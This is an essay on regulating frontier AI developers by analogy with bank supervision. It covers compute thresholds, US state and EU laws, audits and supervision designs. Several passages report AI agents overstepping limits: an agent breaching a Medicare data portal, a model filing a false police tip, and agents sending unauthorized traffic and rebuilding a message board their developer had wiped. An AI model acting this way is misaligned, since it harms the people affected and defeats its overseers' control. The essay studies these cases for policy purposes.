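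Regulators have also proposed changing CAMELS, the system American examiners use to rate banks' capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A critic interviewed by Banking Dive objects that the new version would separate management from the other ratings, although managers' decisions affect all of them. He gives the example of Citibank executives who did not want to spend money on improvements. Examiners lowered Silicon Valley Bank's management rating about seven months before the run, while the bank was still reporting healthy profits and capital, which gives the objection some force.

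## Which AI developers the law covers and who watches them

A bank needs a charter or license before it can take deposits, so officials know in advance which firms to supervise. AI developers can train a model without anyone's permission, so lawmakers have had to invent a test for which developers to regulate. They have relied mainly on how much computing power a developer used.

### The three state laws

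California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The count includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers use to improve a model after its main training run.

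A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a company can't escape the heavier duties by moving the activity into a separate entity, as banks did with conduits.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, summarize their risk assessments in their transparency reports, and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures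 more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

California's attorney general can seek fines only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but face no fines for ignoring them, so the law covers them almost in name only.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It puts the state's AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator. Large developers have to register with the office, renew every two years and pay its costs. The office can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to register and can write new reporting rules.

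Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, largely follows the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (audits from 2028) |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
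| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In California and Illinois, the reports go to agencies that normally handle emergencies such as fires and floods. New York's financial regulator at least has experience examining companies, though not AI companies.

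The federal government may try to shrink this perimeter. A December 2025 executive order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue test. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users.

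A company that offers such a model in the EU has to test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

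Developers send much of the required information to regulators, whereas California has them post it on their websites (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). A regulator can see material that a company would never publish, but outsiders can't check what the regulator does with it.

### How a compute threshold works

A common estimate of the computing needed for a language model's main training run is:

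operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only that fraction. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. If the developer then uses 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model.

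Suppose better methods make training three times as efficient. The developer can then build an equally capable model with about 3.4 × 10^25 operations. The new model is just as dangerous, but it falls below the threshold.

Compute still has advantages as a test. Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and another think tank, noted that compute correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do. It is also fairly easy to measure, and a test based on it spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. They doubted that the test would be enough in the long term, partly because developers would find creative ways to count compute.

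Their comparison is to American financial institutions, which have to report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large payment into several smaller ones. The comparison is useful but probably overstates the danger of deliberate evasion. Splitting a payment is easy, whereas a developer that splits one training run into three usually ends up with three weaker models. Efficiency gains are a bigger problem for the threshold because developers pursue them even when they aren't trying to evade it.

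In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give OpenAI's o1-mini as an early example of a model that such a threshold would probably have missed. OpenAI released it in September 2024 alongside o1, a much larger model that used reinforcement learning to reason before answering. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also do better when they have more time to think about a question, which a threshold for training compute doesn't measure.

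Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count of computing used to train a model should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or training runs that failed partway through. Two states that answer these questions differently could set the same threshold and still disagree about whether a model exceeds it.

### What Anthropic's disclosure means under each law

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post guesses that Anthropic's largest models did exceed the 10^26 threshold.

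In California and New York, Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained or started training even one model above the threshold. But most of the duties apply only to frontier models. For a Claude model below the threshold, Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report or apply its framework, and California encourages but doesn't require it to report incidents. If none of its models exceeded the threshold, Anthropic would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Illinois's law probably works much the same way, since it closely tracks the other two.

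California's whistleblower rules are broader. They protect a frontier developer's safety staff when they report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, even those below the threshold.

The EU's lower threshold would cover many more models. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would be inside the perimeter in Europe but not in California. However, Kaplan also wrote that many Claude models had used considerably less than 10^26, so some may be below the EU's threshold too. To cover those, the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

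Some models could come back under the California and New York laws because both states add later training to the original computing total. A developer that keeps improving the same base model may eventually pass 10^26 operations, even if no single training run is that large. The count starts over when the developer trains a new base model.

The disclosure also suggests that outsiders can't easily check a developer's count. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had typically been too high. Officials would also have struggled to check the count without access to the company's records.

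McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes his criticism of the current threshold more believable.

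A lower compute threshold would help for a while. If training became three times as efficient every year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of efficiency gains. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

### Covering companies instead of models

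Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate a developer as a whole if, for example, it spent more than a certain amount on AI research each year. Governments already regulate banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too fast for product-by-product rules to keep up. This approach would put every Claude model inside the perimeter, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

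Regulating the company would also let regulators deal with risks that aren't tied to any finished model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or someone stealing a new training method. Some of the worst dangers may appear during training, before a developer knows what a model can do, and a rule that applies to the company is already in force then.

Kaplan's disclosure makes this argument much stronger. California and New York already consider a company's revenue, but only if it has trained a large enough model. A company test would remove the model requirement and stop the leading developers from moving in and out of the law's coverage as their methods improve.

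A test based on company spending would do less about smaller companies. If a leading developer can train a very capable model with relatively little computing, a smaller one may eventually do the same while spending too little to meet the test. Size thresholds in banking have the same weakness, as Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought model-based rules should keep a smaller role. Keeping a compute test alongside the spending test would cover some of the developers that the spending test misses.

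### Who is outside

A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very large model before it sells anything. Without $500 million of revenue, it avoids the framework, the regular reports on internal use and the fines in California and New York. If it also trains its model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it has almost no duties under either law. California's legislature knew of this gap and stated in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation might then be needed.

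Foreign developers of open-weight models are harder for the law to reach. They publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the leading closed models by some months. DeepSeek, for example, released an open-weight reasoning model about four months after OpenAI introduced its closed reasoning model, o1.

New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A Chinese model running on servers in New York could therefore be covered if its training took enough computing power. But the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets there, and nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

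The laws also mostly leave out people who modify released models. Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and someone else uses 10^22 operations to remove its safety training. The result is still a frontier model, but California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing that developer used, and the person who made the model more dangerous used one ten-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. The European Commission's guidelines leave a similar gap, since they generally treat a modifier as the model's provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original computing.

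New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. This gap is much smaller, because few universities could afford a training run of this size.

### What developers have to disclose

The state laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer writes its own framework, decides which capabilities would be dangerous and chooses how to respond. California and New York can fine it for breaking its own rules. This gives the published promises some force, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

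Developers in both states can also black out trade secrets and security details, though they have to explain why. A voluntary review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much this could hide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for a good deal.

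### How late authorities learned of the 2026 incidents

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal in Australia's Medicare system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

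California's 15-day reporting deadline was already in force in both cases, but it probably didn't apply to either. It covers only critical safety incidents, which must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a government system and injures nobody would usually not qualify. Even when an incident does qualify, the law requires the developer to inform California's officials, not the organization whose system the agent entered.

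New York's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference, because its law defines an incident the same way. The 72 hours also start only once the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened. Like UBS with its CDOs, an AI developer can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. A shorter deadline doesn't help with that, but an outside examiner with access to the developer's logs might.

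### Audits

Illinois's audits may catch some of what disclosure misses. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. New York's bill originally required outside auditors too, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California considered audits starting in 2030 but dropped them.

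An auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised. But the auditor judges the developer against the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The OCC's checks on Citigroup's guarantees had the same weakness. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so rules on conflicts of interest will be very important.

### Continuing supervision

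No American state yet supervises AI developers the way bank examiners supervise banks. California and New York can receive reports and go to court, but neither state's law lets officials inspect a model or order a developer to change it. New York's office could move toward that kind of supervision by using its power over reporting rules to ask for much more information.

The office has few people to review the material it receives. New York announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. The attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit on November 17 and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The OCC had about 50 examiners at Citibank alone. There are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, so the office doesn't need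 thousands of staff, but it will need some who can judge technical claims that a company's own researchers dispute.

Developers' fees should make it easier to pay for them, but the fees also carry some of the risk that Wilmarth saw in the OCC's reliance on bank fees. States could also share the work. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points to an existing platform for financial regulators that could carry confidential AI safety reports between states.

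The EU comes closest to real supervision, because the Commission can test a model and order changes. The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but many worked on other things, such as funding research and supporting European companies. Its strongest powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

Anthropic has voluntarily offered something similar. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes its plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk teams have. They would see far more than the state officials do and could verify safety practices and report incidents. But they would be there by invitation, much as the SEC was at Bear Stearns. A government examiner with the same access could read everything METR had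 to leave out, keep it confidential, and, if the law allowed it, require changes.

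## Whether covering more AI developers would reduce catastrophic risk

If 2008 was a failure of the regulatory perimeter and AI is like finance, the developers to worry about are the ones no law covers. These include start-ups with little revenue, foreign developers of open-weight models, and companies whose models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In that case, lawmakers should lower the thresholds and extend the law to these developers before something goes wrong.

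If 2008 was a failure of supervision, then by analogy most of the danger from AI is at the few leading developers that the law already covers. Covering more companies would add little until an agency can find out what the leading developers are doing, recognize a serious danger and make them change what they are doing. Wider coverage could also do harm, because a small agency would have less time for each developer and the public might assume that every developer on its list was safe.

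The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which seems to favor the supervision account. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from its agents in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An outside examiner who had asked about the traffic in May might have helped them understand it two months sooner. But Anthropic found several of its cases by searching about 141,000 evaluation transcripts, and a developer that never searches has nothing to disclose. The lack of reported incidents at smaller developers is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

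### A model with invented numbers

Suppose there are n covered developers, each with a chance p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and m uncovered developers, each with a chance q. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n × (1 − q)^m

With five covered developers at 1 percent each and 20 uncovered ones at 0.05 percent each, the risk is about 5.8 percent. Better supervision that halves p removes 2.4 percentage points. Extending the rules to the other 20 developers and halving q removes only 0.5. The answer changes if the uncovered developers are more dangerous:

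| Chance for each uncovered developer (q) | Total risk | Reduction from halving p | Reduction from halving q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 5.8% | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.25% | 9.5% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.5% | 14.0% | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |

The two reforms are about equally useful at 0.25 percent because 20 uncovered developers at 0.25 percent each carry roughly the same total risk as five leading developers at 1 percent each. Above 0.25 percent, the uncovered group can carry more total risk even if each developer in it is much safer than a leading one.

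All these numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. But they show that much of the disagreement is about how much more dangerous a leading developer is than an ordinary one. The leading developers have the strongest models, including some unreleased ones, and use them to do AI research. Smaller developers are some months behind but may spend far less on safeguards. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* suggests that smaller companies' AI applications could be dangerous in areas such as critical infrastructure.

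Uncovered developers' share of the risk will probably grow over time. If only the leading models can help someone make a biological weapon today, cheaper ones may be able to do it in a year or two. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for regulating the most capable models, listed the difficulty of stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading as one of the main problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to cover only large companies, concede that models well behind the frontier might become this dangerous and that they have no very good answer. They would at least invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

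The formula also assumes that developers fail independently. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that they share training data, cloud providers and software tools, so a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. In the extreme case where all five covered developers fail together or not at all, the chance that any of them fails is 1 percent instead of 4.9 percent. Correlation therefore lowers the chance of a failure here, whereas it raised the risk to holders of super senior tranches, who were ruined only when many assets failed together. But five simultaneous failures would be much harder to contain than one, and an examiner who looks at one developer at a time could easily miss what they have in common.

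### When stricter rules push work outside

Goodhart's boundary problem applies here too. Suppose strict new rules halve p to 0.5 percent, which cuts total risk in the original example from 5.8 to 3.4 percent. Some customers, researchers and investors then move to uncovered developers, which become more capable and more dangerous. If q rises from 0.05 to about 0.18 percent, total risk returns to 5.8 percent.

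Alternatively, one of the five covered developers might move to a country without such rules. If its risk stays at 1 percent, the total is 3.9 percent, so most of the benefit remains. Its risk would have to roughly triple after the move to cancel the benefit.

Evidence from banking suggests that leakage usually reduces a rule's benefit without eliminating it. When Britain raised capital requirements for its own banks, foreign branches replaced about a third of the lost lending. It isn't obvious whether leakage would be greater or smaller in AI. A company can't quickly move a data center, and it wants to keep its American and European customers. But researchers can change jobs, and a valuable training method can fit in a short document.

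Current American rules probably cause little of this movement because they require so little, as did the SEC's program for investment banks. Covering more developers matters more as the rules for those already covered get stricter, so lawmakers who want strong supervision at the frontier can't ignore the perimeter for long.

### Spreading supervisors thin

The table compares the benefits of halving p and halving q as if both took the same resources, which they wouldn't. Suppose an agency has enough staff to halve the risk at five leading developers. If it instead spread the same staff evenly over all 25, each would get a fifth of the attention, and each developer's risk would fall by 10 percent instead of 50. In the original example, the total risk would fall by 0.6 points instead of 2.4.

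Even when q is 0.5 percent and the uncovered group carries most of the risk, the agency removes more risk by concentrating its staff on the five (2.2 points) than by spreading them out (1.3 points). A day spent at a developer with a 1 percent risk removes about twice as much risk as a day at one with a 0.5 percent risk, no matter how many lower-risk developers there are.

This assumes that the tenth examiner at a company is as useful as the first, which is unlikely. Once an agency knows the leading developers well, its next hire may do more good at a smaller company that nobody has examined.

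Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar argument for narrow coverage. They expect technical expertise and officials' attention to remain scarce even if money isn't, and their sample law would cover only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. The argument is strongest against full supervision of many companies and much weaker against basic registration, which mostly requires a developer to tell the government that it exists and what it is training. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers of frontier models and of autonomous agents. A register would help an agency decide whom to examine, though it wouldn't make anyone safer by itself.

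### Covering the links

Regulators could also have made the conduits less dangerous without widening the perimeter, by raising the capital charge on the banks' guarantees. The equivalent for AI is to regulate covered companies when they supply or support uncovered ones.

Open-weight models are the clearest example. Suppose 2,000 people modify a released model, and each has a 0.001 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with it. Together they add about 2 percentage points of risk. No agency could examine all 2,000. But if the original developer strengthened its safeguards enough to halve each person's chance, the added risk would fall to about 1 point.

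*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion. Many different people and companies modify models, and their number is growing fast, so regulating them directly could be impractical and discourage innovation. The paper predicts that governments will have to require the original developers to reduce the risks from later modification. This would only work if those developers can build safeguards that survive modification. If they can't, governments' remaining option is to decide which models the developers may release.

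Regulation could also cover cloud companies. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) proposes barring cloud hosts, resellers and other businesses from offering a foreign model in the United States until a regulator has certified it. For open-weight models, the government would keep a register of those that had passed tests, paid for by the public. Any business using one would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

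Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still get around this, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. The argument seems right for accidents, such as an agent damaging a company's systems. It is less convincing for terrorism, because someone planning an attack would have good reason to run the model privately.

The comparison with conduits is also imperfect because a bank that guaranteed a conduit had already promised to take its losses, and regulators only had to make it hold capital against that promise. A developer that publishes a model has usually made no such promise, and a cloud company may not know what its customers are running. Lawmakers would have to make these companies responsible for losses as well as enforce that responsibility.

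### Supervision at the frontier

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Wills argues that governments should borrow the methods of bank supervision. He defines supervision as access to private information combined with discretion to act on it. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer agreed to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

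Supervising AI developers wouldn't require governments to know in advance exactly what a safe model looks like. They could build expertise now and impose strict requirements only when the evidence justified them. Unlike the public, supervisors would also see models that a developer was using internally but hadn't announced.

Wills's approach fits the lessons of 2008 fairly well. Making supervision a condition of training would avoid the weakness of the SEC's voluntary program, and discretion would let officials object to something that broke no rule, such as UBS's $50 billion of super senior tranches. But Wills also suggests starting with compute when deciding whom to supervise, and developers can now train some leading models below the usual threshold, so his approach would need a better test.

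Wills acknowledges other dangers. Supervisors may become too friendly with companies that could offer them much higher salaries, use their discretion arbitrarily, or expand their work into less serious problems. Their access to secrets would also make them a target for hackers. He thinks careful design can keep these problems manageable, but the longer paper behind his post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion.

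The banking record gives more reason for doubt than his post does. Tarullo (2026) notes that after three American bank failures, virtually everyone, including the banking agencies, assigned considerable blame to supervision. These agencies had much more experience and better measures than an AI supervisor would start with, which suggests that a new agency would miss a lot in its early years. Supervision still has value, since risk rose sharply when the Dallas thrifts lost it.

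Some supporters would go further, with what they call dedicated continuous supervision. Each leading developer would have its own permanent team of officials, who would receive regular data, meet staff often and investigate anything that worried them, without having to be based on site. The main argument for this is that a dangerous event could happen during training or internal use, months before the release that would normally prompt a review. Continuous supervision is affordable only while few companies need it. It also increases the danger of capture, because officials who work with one company for years may start to see things its way. Rotating officials and having them compare the same issue across several developers would reduce that danger.

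Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on whether anyone outside a developer can stop it. They propose an independent team inside each leading developer, paid from a common fund so that no company pays its own examiners. A concern would go to a named manager, then the board, then an outside body, with a deadline at each step. Someone the company couldn't dismiss could stop certain actions, such as a very large training run or the release of a highly capable model. They warn that this power has to be used, citing Credit Suisse, where the Swiss regulator raised concerns for years without taking its strongest measure.

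One proposal is to start with a contract and follow it with a law. Its precedent is the New York clearing house, through which the city's banks supervised one another before the Federal Reserve existed. The clearing house investigated members that were the subject of rumors, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. A contract could take effect sooner than a law, but a developer that disliked the result might refuse to renew it. It would also cover only developers that agreed to sign, which are probably not the ones that most need it.

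### A self-regulatory body

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for top AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. The idea's supporters include the Google DeepMind executive Demis Hassabis, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

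Thomas had argued for it that April in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. He argues that developers cut corners on safety because a company that spends more time on testing loses customers and investors to its rivals. If every leading developer had to join the same body and follow the same rules, being cautious would put them at less of a disadvantage. In 2007, Citigroup's chief executive seemed to want something similar for buyout lending.

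The body could also pay salaries that a government agency can't. Thomas puts the going rate for a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. His later design tries to limit the industry's influence by giving independent members a majority on the board and letting a government agency overrule the board. The agency would decide which companies had to join, because established developers could otherwise set the criteria to suit themselves. If the body failed to write a rule the agency had requested, the agency could write its own.

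Critics still worry about the funding. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to that of the credit rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe. They also want evaluators to have guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, because companies now usually decide what evaluators can see.

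FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas thinks a small membership would be easier to watch, which is probably true, but each member would have much more influence. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts self-regulation as one part of the system but not as a substitute for public oversight, and warns against rules that benefit a few established companies.

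Others want something narrower. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favors independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a system in which accredited evaluators would test some frontier models and a federal agency would make the final decision on whether to block a release. The evaluators could add expertise, but someone would still have to check the quality of their tests.

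### Lessons from the OECD paper

*Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper Philipp Paech wrote for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, applies the lessons of finance to technology in general. It draws on eighteen case studies, according to Paech's summary of its lessons, *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (LSE, 2026).

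Paech combines parts of both accounts. Regulators failed to see risks in shadow banking, so he wants reporting duties in place before a crisis. He also wants regulators to treat activities that carry the same risks alike, whatever their legal form, and to act on forecasts of harm without waiting for it to happen. All this requires skilled supervisors, and he expects it to cost at least as much as the reforms after 2008.

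Early reporting is a good reason to extend some duties beyond the leading developers. But treating similar activities alike is harder in AI than in finance. An official can usually tell from a firm's accounts that it borrows short-term to buy long-term assets, whereas people can only find out whether two AI models are equally dangerous by testing them, and the tests may give conflicting results. Paech himself considers coordination harder in the digital economy, because bank regulators at least agreed that they wanted stability, while governments disagree about privacy, competition and free expression.

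### Cost, competition and capture

Opponents of wider coverage make a strong argument that compliance costs would weigh most heavily on small developers. If compliance cost $10 million a year, mostly for staff that any covered company would need, it would take 1 percent of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year and half the budget of one that spends $20 million. The smaller developer might give up or sell itself to a larger one.

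Mehta calls this a compliance moat, because rules that only large developers can afford protect them from competition. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions, so the cost of compliance hardly matters. His reply works for the leading developers, but it is weaker when the rules also cover smaller ones. If a newcomer can now build a very capable model for much less, compliance could be a large part of its costs.

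Losing small developers could also make AI more dangerous. If everyone relied on three companies' models, one flaw could affect a large part of the economy. Some small developers also build security tools or test other companies' models. But having fewer developers would mean fewer chances for one of them to cause a catastrophe, so it's unclear whether losing the small ones would raise or lower the overall risk.

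Large developers can capture a regulator by hiring former officials, supplying most of the technical advice and lobbying for rules that suit them. Mehta also worries about a second form of capture, in which a government uses safety powers to punish developers it dislikes or to demand help with surveillance. Both dangers grow with the regulator's power, so they are arguments against strong supervision as well as wide coverage. He suggests limits on how officials can use the information, court review, and an expiry date after which the system ends unless lawmakers renew it.

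Lawmakers could reduce these costs by basing each developer's duties on how dangerous its models are. A small developer might only have to register and report serious incidents, while those with the most dangerous models would face full supervision. But a short list of duties tends to grow, and Wills includes this kind of expansion among the risks of his own proposal.

### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

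Finance and AI differ most in what can be done after a failure. In 2008 the Federal Reserve could lend to firms that nobody else would fund, and governments could put in capital and guarantee debts. These measures were expensive, but they stopped the panic. Mehta points out that nothing equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system that has spread beyond its developer's control. Lending couldn't reverse a pandemic started with an AI-designed pathogen either.

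Prevention is therefore worth more in AI than it was in banking, whichever account of 2008 is right. This also weakens the argument for waiting until a group of developers has proved dangerous before covering it. Fines and lawsuits can't do much, because a company that has caused a catastrophe won't be able to pay for the damage.

Regulators also lack a measure like the capital ratio for AI. That ratio had serious flaws before 2008, but an examiner could check a bank's accounts and calculate it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but an examiner would have no way to audit that estimate.

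Mehta proposes a rough substitute that multiplies a model's training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, for how independently it can act and how widely people use it:

compute at risk = compute × autonomy × reach

A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4, would score 4 × 10^25. If its developer argued successfully for an autonomy of 0.25, the score would halve, and the required safeguards might too. Banks did much the same with risk weights. A powerful model kept in isolation would also score near zero until someone connected it to the internet, so Mehta adds a minimum for reach. He acknowledges that such scores could give false assurance and wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

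Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. They would certify a developer's processes and monitor the developer continuously, instead of certifying a model once, because models keep changing. This makes sense, but examiners would also have to look at what a model can do, since checks on process alone failed at Citibank.

Investors gave at least some warning in 2008, when they demanded more interest from Bear Stearns. Mehta sees no similar market that continually prices the danger from an AI developer. There is also much less time to respond. INSEAD Knowledge notes that international banking rules aim to keep a bank going for 30 days while governments coordinate, but suggests that a serious AI crisis would need a response within a day. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation takes to build and how long outsiders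 take to check it. A growing gap would show that checking was falling behind, though it wouldn't prove that a model was dangerous.

A supervisor's orders may also be less effective when the firm receiving them has to control an AI in turn. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) makes this point about banks that use AI, and it also applies to developers. A bank can sell its mortgage bonds when told to, even if it has to accept a low price, but a developer told to stop its agents from communicating might try and fail. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had set up without permission, and the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

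Finally, nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. Regulators can close a bank, and a conduit shrinks as its debts fall due, but a released model stays available even if its developer shuts down. Each release can therefore permanently increase what people outside the regulation can do. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that public weights also leave supervisors with no company to work inside. To prevent a dangerous release, an official has to know about the model and have the power to stop its developer before the weights go online.
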